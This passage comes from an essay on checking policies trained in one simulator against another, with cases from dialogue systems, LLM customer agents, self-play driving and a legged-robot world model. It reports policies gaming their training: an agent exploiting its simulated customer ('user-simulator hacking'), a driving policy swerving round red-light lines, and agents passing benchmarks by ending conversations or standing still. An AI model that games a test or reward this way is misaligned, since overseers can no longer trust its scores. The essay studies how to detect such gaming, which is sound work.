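where rank(aᵢ) is the action's place in the learned strategy's order of preference. An action that the strategy would have chosen itself counts as 1, and its third choice counts as 1/3. The correlation between similarity and score was highest for the Pietquin strategy, at 0.28. The Levin strategy came second with 0.21, and the Bigram strategy had 0.16.

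This puts the Bigram strategy last again, but the evidence against it is weaker than it looks. Schatzmann and colleagues treat its correlation as statistically insignificant because it is below 0.195, the usual threshold for about 100 observations. For 643 independent conversations, the threshold would be about 0.08. The true threshold lies somewhere in between, because at most 97 people took part and so the conversations were not all independent.

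The check also can't evaluate the opening with four questions, because it relies on conversations in which the systems asked for much less at a time.

### Users who don't cooperate

Lemon and Liu (2007), in *Dialogue Policy Learning for combinations of Noise and User Simulation*, directly varied how cooperative the simulated user was. Their task had three details instead of four. Their cooperative user replies with probabilities estimated from the Communicator recordings, which Schatzmann and colleagues had also used. Their uncooperative user chooses among all possible replies with equal probability, so it is as likely to stay silent as to answer. They also varied how often the system misheard, trained a strategy for each of the four combinations of user and error rate, and ran each strategy for 1,000 conversations in all four.

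| Trained with | Cooperative, low noise | Cooperative, high noise | Uncooperative, low noise | Uncooperative, high noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative, low noise | 73.66 | 49.64 | 23.67 | 9.99 |
| Cooperative, high noise | 74.72 | 50.08 | 27.84 | 14.40 |
| Uncooperative, low noise | 54.86 | 21.07 | 37.62 | 8.93 |
| Uncooperative, high noise | 54.48 | 25.36 | 39.37 | 10.22 |

Lemon and Liu's table doesn't support their conclusion that strategies trained on uncooperative users perform well with cooperative ones, but not the other way round. At the same noise level, every strategy scores higher with cooperative users, because they are easier. In both columns for cooperative users, the strategies trained on uncooperative users score about 19 to 29 points below the others. With cooperative users and high noise, both also score below a hand-written strategy, which scored 36.43. A strategy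 trained on cooperative users scores best in the hardest column.

The finding about noise is better supported. When the type of user was the same in training and testing, the strategy trained with high noise always scored higher, even when tested in low noise, although one of the four differences was not statistically significant. A designer who doesn't know how noisy the real phone lines will be should train with high noise.

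All of this ran in one program with different settings, which is a weak form of independence. Lemon and Liu also intended the uncooperative user as an extreme case rather than a realistic one, and a person who replies at random is very different from one who is impatient.

### Language models as customers

Designers now often have a language model play the user. In *LOGIGEN*, researchers at Baidu and Tsinghua University trained customer-service agents this way. The agent talks to the simulated customer and changes records in a database, and it succeeds only if the final database matches a target exactly. Sounding convincing is therefore not enough, but the agent can still learn the habits of that particular customer.

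Researchers trained the same agent twice with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the customer, once at a temperature of 0.1, which makes replies predictable, and once at 1.0. The agent trained with predictable customers learned faster and earned more reward. On a separate benchmark, it maintained its score throughout training when DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer. When GPT-4.1 played the customer instead, its score on retail tasks peaked after 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply. The agent trained with the higher-temperature customer held steady or improved with GPT-4.1 and eventually scored higher than the first agent.

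The researchers call this "user-simulator hacking" and suggest that such an agent may learn phrasings that draw extra hints from its customer. The scores don't confirm this, since the agent may instead have adapted to the way DeepSeek-V3.2 expresses itself and become worse at understanding anyone else. In either case, the designers couldn't have seen the problem in the scores with the training customer, but regular tests with GPT-4.1 would have shown them when to stop.

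The main result in *LOGIGEN* has a related weakness. The final 32-billion-parameter agent completes 79.5% of the benchmark's tasks, but DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer in both training and testing. GPT-5's listed score of 80.0% came from a test in which GPT-4.1 played the customer. However, the final agent was trained at the higher temperature, which transferred well in the smaller experiment, so its score may hold up with other customers.

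Training with an overly agreeable simulated user can make a policy worse. In *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained a small assistant with an ordinary language model playing the user. On document editing, the assistant's BLEU score, which measures overlap with a target text, fell from 32.2 before training to 26.1 after. The researchers attribute the drop to simulated users who accept bad edits or give away the answer. The same training raised accuracy on a mathematics tutoring task from 82.3% to 89.3%, so the damage depends on the task.

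When Wang and colleagues first fine-tuned the simulated user on example conversations, the scores rose to 34.6 and 91.5%. A larger language model had played the user in those conversations, so the improvement is weak evidence about real people, although they describe the fine-tuned user as aligned with human behaviour.

They also derive a limit on how far simulated and real scores can diverge. Suppose a conversation has H turns, numbered from 0, and δᵢ measures how much the simulated user's replies differ from a real user's at turn i. If R_max is the largest possible reward per turn, then

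|J_R(π) − J_T(π)| ≤ R_max Σᵢ (H − i) δᵢ.

Early errors count for more because they affect every later turn. If δ is the same at every turn, the sum is δH(H + 1)/2, which is 15δ for five turns and 55δ for ten. The actual gap may be much smaller than this upper limit, but the limit's growth with each turn is a reason to run test conversations at their full length.

### Nine unfamiliar users

In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) ran a larger cross-test. To build a simulated user, they first trained a nine-billion-parameter language model to predict what people say next to an assistant. They then trained it on 2,155 conversations in which people had explained their reasons for each message. Finally, they rewarded it for imitating 13 habits of real users, such as adding requirements late or declining to answer a clarifying question.

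They froze this simulated user, also called MIMESIS, and trained an agent with it. They trained a second agent in the same way, but with GPT-5.5 as the user. A third agent trained with MIMESIS and was also coached using the private thoughts that MIMESIS produces alongside its replies. All the agents then worked through tasks in eight environments, three of them new, with the user played by nine language models that had not had that role in training.

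The untrained agent's overall score averaged 18.5 across the nine users. Training with GPT-5.5 raised it to 26.1, training with MIMESIS to 29.5, and coaching to 31.1. The agent trained with MIMESIS outscored the one trained with GPT-5.5 with every user, by 1.5 to 4.6 points. Both agents improved considerably even with users that were not part of their training.

The nine users are not fully independent. GPT-5.6 comes from the same company as GPT-5.5, and it also labelled the examples from which Phan and colleagues derived the 13 habits. Two others are Claude models from Anthropic. Osim-8B seems to come from the OdysSim project, which also supplied conversations and training tasks for MIMESIS. These links don't appear to explain the result, because the advantage of training with MIMESIS is 3.6 points with Osim-8B and 4.3 with GPT-5.6, close to the average of 3.4.

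Other dependencies are harder to rule out. All nine users are language models, which tend to make correlated errors. They also all work in the same eight environments, so an agent that exploits a faulty scoring rule would do well with any of them. The nine comparisons also involve the same two trained agents. If one agent had a lucky training run, it would have an advantage with all nine users.

The overall scores also hide a problem with persuasion, one of the five training environments. This table shows the persuasion scores with four of the users.

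| User in the test | Untrained agent | Trained with GPT-5.5 | Trained with MIMESIS | Trained with MIMESIS and coaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 57.5 | 45.2 | 61.9 | 68.7 |
| HumanLM-8B | 46.0 | 38.5 | 46.0 | 65.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.8 | 38.5 | 42.9 | 28.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 32.9 | 22.2 | 26.6 | 13.9 |

The agent trained with GPT-5.5 was less persuasive than the untrained agent with each of the eight simulated users that played the part. (Claude Opus 5 refused to play the part, so every agent scored zero with it.) If the trained agent persuades GPT-5.5 well, it probably learned something specific to GPT-5.5.

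The coached agent did better than the untrained one with five of the eight users and worse with the other three. It seems to have learned a style of argument that works on some user models and backfires with others. Its overall score across all nine users is still the highest, so a designer who looked only at overall scores would miss the three worse results.

### Comparisons with real people

Phan and colleagues also compared simulated customers with real ones on τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks, with GPT-5.5 as the agent throughout. The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks when real people played the customer, and between 82.4% and 84.4% when leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did.

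The success rates from these three simulated customers are within two percentage points of one another, and all are about 20 points above the real one. A designer who trained with one and tested with the other two would see consistent scores and no sign of the shared error. Two small general-purpose models gave success rates 15 to 16 points below the real one. Simulators built for the purpose, including MIMESIS, gave rates within about 10 points of it.

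Even if this error left comparisons between agents intact, an agent trained only with such customers would get little practice with difficult ones.

Attempts to make simulated users more difficult can also make them more difficult than real people. In one τ-bench task, the customer is a private person who wants to exchange a desk lamp. The real participant asked why the agent needed a name and postcode, then gave both. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5 gave identifying details without objecting. MIMESIS kept refusing and asked for a transfer.

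Suh and colleagues tested their trained policies on real people. They trained one assistant with a language model prompted to role-play a user, and another with a model fine-tuned on real users' messages. In their study, 283 participants worked on a piece of writing for at least five turns. At each turn, they chose between replies from two of three assistants: the two trained ones and the original assistant before this training.

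| Assistant | Score with role-playing user | Score with fine-tuned user | Score with second fine-tuned user | Share of choices won against untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 68.5 | 60.9 | 61.1 | – |
| Trained with role-playing user | 88.5 | 72.9 | 73.0 | 50.6% |
| Trained with fine-tuned user | 88.7 | 82.5 | 82.8 | 58.1% |

Real people showed no clear preference for the assistant trained with the role-playing user. Its share was 50.6% (95% confidence interval 46.5% to 54.9%). Yet it led the untrained assistant by 20 points with that simulated user and by 12 with each of the fine-tuned users, so it would have passed a test that only required beating the baseline.

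Relative gain is a clearer warning sign. Measured against the best assistant in each column, the relative gain of the assistant trained with the role-playing user falls from 0.99 with its own user to 0.55 with the second fine-tuned user. Nobody trained an assistant with that second user, so the best attainable score may be higher and the true relative gain lower.

The scoring may explain part of the discrepancy. The cross-test used the training reward, an average of two judge models' scores, so a habit that those judges scored highly would have raised an assistant's score with any user. Suh and colleagues also compared the assistants on WildBench, a set of real users' requests, using three different models as judges. The assistant trained with the role-playing user beat the untrained one 55.4% of the time, and the one trained with the fine-tuned user beat it 68.4% of the time. The tasks also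 differed, since the participants wrote only blog posts, creative pieces and personal statements.

The cross-test ranked the right assistant first. Suh and colleagues suggest using such tests as a practical substitute for testing with people. Their results support this for choosing between trained assistants, but much less for deciding whether training has helped at all.

In other experiments, they gave the role-playing user real opening messages in one version and added personas, such as an impatient one, in another. Both changes produced better assistants, but the fine-tuned user produced the best ones. Enlarging the fine-tuned user brought a significant gain, but switching the role-playing user to a larger, newer model did not.

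In conversations with the fine-tuned user, the gap between an assistant trained with that user and one trained with a role-playing user grew over the turns, so a test that stopped after the first reply would have missed much of it. The gap stayed roughly flat when the assistants talked to the role-playing user.

### Driving among unfamiliar cars

Driving policies can learn by *self-play*, in which copies of one policy drive all the moving cars. This requires no recordings of human drivers, but the other drivers in training make decisions the same way the policy does. Gigaflow (2025), a large self-play system, reportedly drove more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents in which a car crashed or left the road. Copies of the policy also drove the other cars in that test, so the score comes from the training simulator.

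CARLA, a more detailed driving simulator, is a stronger test because separate software controls its other cars. CARLA's driving score combines how much of a route the car completes with penalties for violations. Gigaflow's policy had trained only among copies of itself, but it drove well among these unfamiliar cars, scoring between 92 and 99 out of 100 on three sets of routes.

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, tried a similar approach with much less success. They trained two small neural networks in the PufferDrive simulator, on a map of Tartu, the Estonian city where they hope to use the policy. On the same three sets of CARLA routes, the networks scored between 17 and 30. The networks also did worse than Gigaflow on Waymax, another driving simulator.

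Sisask and colleagues then watched recordings of the failures. They attribute about 84% of the 110 red-light violations to a difference between the two simulators' rules. PufferDrive penalizes a car for touching the stop line while the light is red. CARLA also penalizes a car that has crossed the line but is not fully in the junction when the light changes. Most of these violations are therefore weak evidence about whether the policy drives safely.

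In the other 16%, the policy exploited the way PufferDrive represents a red light, which is as a line across the lane that enters the junction. The policy had learned to swerve into the oncoming lane, drive round the end of the line and cross the junction without a penalty. This failed in CARLA, which detects red-light violations differently. Gigaflow's policy committed very few red-light violations, although Sisask and colleagues believe that Gigaflow modelled traffic lights in nearly the same way as PufferDrive.

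The map of Tartu doesn't distinguish stop signs from yield signs, so training included no penalty for failing to stop. In 62% of the 117 stop-sign violations, the car had nobody to yield to. In another 24%, it stopped for another vehicle, but in the wrong place. In the remaining 14%, it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation.

The policy also became stuck in 17% of the scenarios. In some of these, it pulled out to pass a vehicle and met an oncoming car. Both braked, and neither moved out of the way. In training, the oncoming car would have been another copy of the policy, which may have learned to give way. CARLA's cars don't give way, and a policy that relies on other drivers to make room would have the same difficulty with some real drivers.

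Running a policy on new maps in PufferDrive would be a much weaker test than running it in CARLA. This table shows which of the failures new maps would probably reveal.

| Failure in CARLA | Probable cause | Would new maps in PufferDrive reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Driving round a red light | Stop lines cover only one lane | No, new maps would have the same kind of line |
| Not stopping at stop signs | Training has no penalty for it | No, the score would still ignore it |
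| Standoff with an oncoming car | The policy expects others to give way | No, copies of the policy would still drive the other cars |
| Stopping in the middle of a tight turn | The road shape is unfamiliar | Yes |

Gigaflow was trained on the type of synthetic map CARLA uses, so its CARLA test changed the simulator but not the style of road, whereas Sisask and colleagues changed both. Their networks were also about ten times smaller than Gigaflow's, so we can't tell how much of the gap in scores comes from the roads, the simulator or the training. Running their policies on CARLA's maps inside PufferDrive would isolate the effect of the roads.

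CARLA was also not entirely unseen during development. Policies trained without random variation in how strongly each car responds to steering and acceleration made no meaningful progress there, because they steered too much or too little. Sisask and colleagues included that variation in training, so what they learned from CARLA probably helped shape the policies they tested in it.

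## Interpreting a failure and a pass

The driving policy from Tartu lost points in CARLA both because it had learned to exploit its training simulator and because it broke rules that simulator lacked. The score alone could not distinguish these two causes.

A fall in score between T and H has at least four possible causes. The policy may exploit an error in T, the port may be faulty, or H may be wrong. T and H may also differ on an unsettled question, such as how many high earners would delay a bonus.

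### Finding the cause of a fall

Five checks can separate these causes. The table lists them in rough order of effort and shows how they apply to the alternating tax, which collects 90 in T and 30 in H, compared with 60 for the constant rate.

| Check | Result for the alternating tax | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Run the baseline and other known policies in H, with the delay option off | The constant rate collects 60 and the 20%/40% schedule collects 70, as expected | The port works |
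| Score versions of the policy saved during training | As the score in T rises to 70, 80 and 90, the score in H falls to 50, 40 and 30 | More alternation does more harm in H |
| Find where the simulators diverge | Only the year of the bonus differs | Delayed bonuses cause the fall |
| Add the delay option to T and retrain | The search keeps the constant rate if more than half of high earners delay | The gain requires most of them not to delay |
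| Compare the behaviour with data | Danish employees did move salary between years | T is wrong, and H may exaggerate |

Some falls happen by chance. Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) note in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* that the same driving test can pass once and fail the next time in the same simulator, possibly because of timing problems. The tester should therefore repeat the run before looking for a deeper cause.

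Testers can then check the port by running known policies. They can also compare quantities that follow from a definition, which must be the same in any two correct simulators. In *Multiple models for outbreak decision support in the face of uncertainty* (2023), Shea, Borchering and colleagues asked 16 research groups to project what would happen if a US county reopened its workplaces during the COVID-19 pandemic. One option kept nonessential workplaces closed for the full six months, so every model should have given the same number of closed days. The first answers varied widely because the groups had counted from different dates. After a discussion, they all gave the same number. Their projections of infections still varied, partly because the groups disagreed about how the disease spreads. Even so, all 17 models projected the most infections under immediate reopening.

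Scoring saved versions of the policy can show when the problem began. If the score in H rises and then falls while the score in T keeps rising, as happened with unfamiliar customers in *LOGIGEN*, the policy has probably started to exploit T. A faulty port usually lowers the score in H from the start. But the alternating tax also does worse in H from the start, because any alternation gives high earners a reason to delay. The port with quarters and years mixed up would have produced the same scores of 50, 40 and 30, so the tester should run the known policies first.

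To find where the simulators diverge, the tester starts both from the same conditions, records what each simulated person does and looks for the first difference. The tester also switches off one behaviour at a time in H to measure how much of the fall each behaviour explains. Without the delay option, the alternating tax collects 90 in H again, so delays explain the whole fall.

If there are too many behaviours to inspect by hand, a learning program can search for the differences. Dann and colleagues prove that finding the policy for which a simulator's value estimate is most wrong is equivalent to a reinforcement-learning problem in which the reward is an error measured at each step. With H in place of reality, a similar search would find the situations where T and H differ most.

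This comparison sometimes shows that H is at fault. *AETHER* (2026) tested four driving planners in scenes reconstructed from recordings. When the other cars repeated their recorded movements, 39 to 47% of episodes ended in a collision, mostly because a replayed car drove into a tested car that had left its recorded path. When the other cars could react, these collisions fell from 195 to 9 in 656 matched episodes, while collisions that were the planner's fault did not change significantly. A tester who relied on the replayed cars would have blamed the planners for most of the crashes. However, nobody has checked whether the reactive cars drive like real people.

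A simulated person can also cause a failure by abandoning the task. In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) had seven language models play the customer, while GPT-5.5 always played the agent. When a customer departed from its assigned goal, the agent's success rate was about 50 percentage points lower on average.

A simulator that learned from recordings is especially likely to be wrong about a new policy. Suh and colleagues point out that a changed assistant leads conversations into situations the recordings don't cover. They suggest starting from a real conversation and simulating only a few more turns. This limits the errors in H, but it can miss problems that build up over a long conversation.

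### Which simulator is wrong?

The first four checks identify the behaviour that the gain depends on, but they can't show which simulator describes it correctly. Retraining does narrow what the designer needs to measure. The alternating tax beats the constant rate only if fewer than half of high earners delay their bonuses, so the designer needs only an estimate of that share, not a complete theory of tax avoidance.

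If payroll data show that the share is near 90%, the policy exploited T. If they show that it is near 10%, H is wrong and the tax works. If they only narrow it to between 30% and 70%, the tax could gain 12 or lose 12 compared with the constant rate. In that case, the data don't resolve the disagreement between the two simulators, so they don't justify calling the fall "exploitation".

### The robot that fell

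Singh's audit of November 2026 is a detailed example of such a diagnosis. It concerns physics rather than people, but most of the checks work the same way. Singh examined the Robotic World Model, a neural network that predicts how a four-legged robot will move. A policy can learn to walk entirely within its predictions, which Singh calls imagination.

Singh rebuilt the network and trained new copies on the 200-second recording of simulated walking that the original researchers had released. These copies served as training simulators. The test took place in a separate physics simulator that Singh had built by hand.

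Policies trained in three of the rebuilt copies fell in all 80 test episodes, although at most 0.2% of imagined episodes inside the copies had ended in a fall. A policy trained in the original network fell in 10% of its test episodes, even though it had scored worse in imagination than the other policies.

The baseline check went well. The original researchers' own policy fell in only 1 of 80 episodes, so the physics simulator and its port could support a walking robot. Singh then looked for what the failed policies had in common and found several problems:

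- The recording contained no falls, so the part of the network that predicts the end of an episode had nothing to learn from. Even when Singh gave the copies the robot's true recent movements, they predicted at most 12% of real falls in the last 0.2 seconds before they happened.
- The failed policies had moved into unfamiliar territory. Their imagined states and commands were 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the training data than those of the original researchers' policy.
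- Only 12.8% of the walking speeds and turning rates used in policy training were close to any in the recording.

Singh concludes that the policies had found regions where the simulator's errors favoured them. A simulated customer trained only on completed calls could also err in a policy's favour, because its training data includes no customers who hung up early.

Singh then tried to repair the training simulator with 6 million examples from the physics simulator, including random movements and the behaviour of earlier policies. The new policies still didn't walk. One repaired simulator penalized movements on which its five internal predictors disagreed, and a policy trained there learned to end each simulated episode immediately to avoid the penalty. Singh traced part of the problem to mistakes in the new training setup, so the failed repair neither refutes nor confirms the diagnosis.

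More accurate predictions did not reliably help. One repaired simulator predicted the test physics better than the original network at 1, 8 and 100 steps. Yet the original researchers' policy, which walks well in the physics simulator, fell in 39% of imagined episodes in the repaired simulator. Running a trusted policy inside T before training can therefore reveal a problem that does not show up in prediction errors. Across the original network and 18 modified versions of it, this check was good at ranking the simulators by how well the policies trained in them walked. However, it may only have measured how much each version differed from the original, and some designers have no trusted policy to run.

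The audit also found a timing error of a kind that can break a port. The released evaluation code fed each motor command to the network one step late, which raised the network's one-step prediction error by 55%. Singh noticed the mistake because all twelve commands were exactly zero whenever the robot restarted, and those zeros showed how the commands lined up with the movements.

The physics simulator may have errors of its own. It passed the baseline check with a policy that walks normally, but the failed policies behaved in ways that this check didn't cover. Singh studied one robot with one gait on flat ground and didn't run any tests on a real robot.

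### What a pass is worth

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a policy exploits T. Call a policy honest if its gain doesn't depend on an error in T, and suppose that honest policies pass in H 90% of the time. An exploiting policy passes whenever H shares the flaw, which has probability s, and fails otherwise. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a policy that passed is exploiting T is

0.5s / (0.5s + 0.5 × 0.9) = s / (s + 0.9).

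The next table gives this chance for several values of s. The first four values come from the earlier invented example of simulators built by separate teams. In that example, s is 0.66 when both teams find the same behaviours hard to model.

| Chance that H shares the flaw | Chance of exploitation after a pass | Chance of exploitation after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.036 | 4% | 91% |
| 0.098 | 10% | 90% |
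| 0.35 | 28% | 87% |
| 0.66 | 42% | 77% |
| 0.90 | 50% | 50% |

A pass lowers the 50% to about 10% if s is 0.098, but only to about 42% if s is 0.66. In the last row, exploiting and honest policies pass equally often, so the test provides no information.

When the simulators are likely to share errors, a failure is more informative than a pass. With s at 0.66, a failure raises the chance of exploitation by 27 percentage points, while a pass lowers it by 8. This assumes that honest policies rarely fail. If faulty ports and errors in H made them fail 40% of the time, a failure with s at 0.098 would raise the chance to 69% instead of 90%.

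A second pass may add very little if the third team, though also working in isolation, finds the same behaviours hard. A flaw shared by T and H very probably involves a hard behaviour, so the third simulator has it too with probability 0.80. If honest policies pass each test independently, a second pass then lowers the chance of exploitation only from 42% to 39%. It would lower the chance to 7% if the third team used a method whose hard behaviours overlapped with the others' only by chance.

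These calculations also depend on the initial estimate of the chance of exploitation. If the designer has good reason to set it at 10%, a pass with s at 0.66 lowers it to 7.5%. The initial estimate should be higher for a policy that does something strange, such as taxing nobody every other year, than for one that slightly adjusts current practice.

### Simulators that pass everything

A simulated customer can make a test too easy without affecting the score much. Jain and Sandhu's customers had instructions to give information only when the agent asked for it, but one opened the conversation with its name and phone number. Across all seven customers, the customer broke at least one instruction in 24.4% of successful conversations, most often by giving information too early. This lowered the agent's success rate by only about 4 points on average, but the agent had less to do and made about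 one fewer tool call per successful conversation. An agent that never learned to ask the right questions might pass with such a customer.

Jain and Sandhu measured whether simulated customers followed instructions, not whether they behaved like real people. A language model also wrote the criteria and graded the conversations, with only limited human checks. Checking the simulated people separately from the policy is still useful. In telephone support, the agent had the same 94.7% success rate with two simulated customers, although one followed all its instructions in 47% of conversations and the other in 74%.

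A tester can also make the customers more demanding. *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation* (2026) searches for users who are difficult to deal with but still pursue their original goal. Without that restriction, a customer could make any policy fail by changing the goal.

The tester can check whether H detects exploitation by putting a deliberate error into a copy of T, training a policy to exploit it and running that policy in H. If the policy passes, H is too weak to use. If it fails, H can detect at least one kind of exploitation. This check doesn't show whether T and H share errors, because the tester added the error only to the copy of T.

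### Policies that pass by doing little

In some tasks, the correct action is to do nothing. In τ-bench, the set of customer-service tasks that Phan and colleagues used, an agent asked to refund a non-refundable ticket should refuse and leave the database unchanged. An agent that ends the conversation immediately also leaves it unchanged. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that such an agent scored 38% on the airline tasks and 6% on the retail tasks.

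Singh's first robot score had a similar weakness. Policies trained in the two most damaged simulators stood still, so they never fell, and those simulators ranked third and fourth out of nine. Singh then added a score for following the commanded speed and direction. The original researchers' policy scores 0.942 on this measure, and standing still scores 0.069. A tester can prevent this mistake by including a policy that does nothing among the baselines.

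A policy may also pass because the conditions under which it would do harm never occur in H. If nobody in H receives a bonus, for example, the alternating tax collects as much as the constant rate and passes any test that only requires it to match the baseline. The tester should record how often the policy acts differently from the baseline in H, and whether the situations that produced its gain in T ever arise there.

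### What to do after the test

The designer should reject the policy if the data contradict the behaviour that the gain depends on. Rejection is also reasonable if the possible gain is too small to justify further work. Rejecting the policy usually means keeping the baseline, so the designer should check that the baseline doesn't have the same weakness.

When the missing behaviour is clear, the designer can repair T and train a new policy. The designer then has to test the new policy on a simulator that nobody has used yet, because the results on H have influenced the policy's training. Phan and colleagues found that training agents with a more realistic user helped, but Singh's attempt shows that adding realistic data is not always enough.

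If a policy fails only in certain situations, it makes sense to restrict it to the others. For example, a designer could use Phan and colleagues' coached agent for most tasks and keep the untrained agent for persuasion, where coaching sometimes backfired. Restricting the alternating tax wouldn't help, because even a small difference between the two years' rates loses revenue in H. A restriction chosen after seeing the results in H needs a new test.

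If T and H genuinely disagree, the designer needs evidence from real people. Existing records may not contain it. *Exploration & Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a shop that sells out. Its records show that customers bought everything in stock, but not whether they would have bought more. Collecting more records under the same ordering policy doesn't show this either.

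Shea and colleagues compared their combined projection for staying closed with 84 real counties of similar size that had kept restrictions in place until November 2020. The median county recorded 48 deaths, while the projection had a median of 73 with a wide range around it. This supports the projection for staying closed but doesn't test the projections for the three reopening plans.

An experiment can fill such a gap. Parikh and colleagues study simulators that become outdated when the world changes. They prove that if a change affects only actions the current policy never takes, nobody can detect it without trying those actions. If the current policy is still the best one, each trial lowers the expected result. Trying the actions on a random sample for a fixed period can limit the loss. In their simulation of vending machines, experiments usually did best when stocking mistakes were expensive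 and demand had changed at many machines. When mistakes were cheap, extra data improved results by a few percent at most.

For the alternating tax, the experiment should measure what share of high earners delay their bonuses, because the simulators disagree about this behaviour. A random sample of 100 would estimate the share to within about 10 percentage points. A short trial could still mislead, because people may respond differently to a temporary change than to a lasting one, as with Lucas's investment tax credit. The trial would therefore need to include at least one full cycle of high and low rates.

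### Should one failure be a veto?

A veto makes most sense for a policy that would be hard to reverse. One credible failure shows how the policy could harm people, and good scores elsewhere don't remove that possibility. A veto also protects against wishful thinking, because designers who want to adopt a policy can nearly always find something wrong with the simulator it failed in and have less reason to look for faults in the simulators it passed in.

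A policy can guard against the worst case with only a moderate loss in expected performance. Kuester and Wieland (2005), in *Insurance Policies for Monetary Policy in the Euro Area*, found this when they looked for the interest-rate policy with the smallest worst-case loss across four models that the European Central Bank used. However, the beliefs that would justify choosing that policy gave heavy weight to one of the four models.

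If any simulator can veto a policy, the most pessimistic one can decide the outcome even if it is the least plausible. Sims, in *Pitfalls of a Minimax Approach to Model Uncertainty*, calls worst-case methods "appealing shortcut approximations" and denies that they improve on decisions based on probabilities. *Policymaking under uncertainty* describes the usual alternative, which is to assign a probability to each possibility and choose the policy with the smallest expected loss.

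Suppose a policy gains 30 if T is right and loses 3 if H is right, and H has a 10% chance of being right. The expected gain is 26.7, but a veto rule would reject the policy. If the loss in H were 300, the expected result would be a loss of 3, and the policy should be rejected even without a veto rule. But designers rarely have a sound basis for the 10%.

A strict veto also penalizes thorough testing. If an honest policy passes each test 90% of the time and the tests are independent, it has a 73% chance of passing three tests and a 35% chance of passing ten, so a designer who knows this will prefer to run three.

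Sorokin and colleagues do almost the opposite of a veto. They look for roads on which lane-keeping software fails, and count a failure as valid only if it occurs in all three of their simulators. Searching with several simulators at once raised the share of valid failures from 47% to 70%. Requiring all the simulators to agree is sensible for engineers who don't want to spend time on simulator bugs, but in a policy test it could discard the most useful result. For example, if H is the only simulator in which high earners can delay a bonus, the alternating tax will fail only there.

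A failure in a simulator that has passed its own checks should block adoption of the policy until someone finds the cause. If the cause is a faulty port or a clear error in H, the tester can correct it, record the correction and rerun the test. If the simulators really do disagree and the data can't show which is right, the decision should depend on how much harm the policy could do before anyone could withdraw it. A dialogue policy that might annoy a few hundred customers for a day may be worth trying, but a tax that people will plan their careers around needs stronger evidence.
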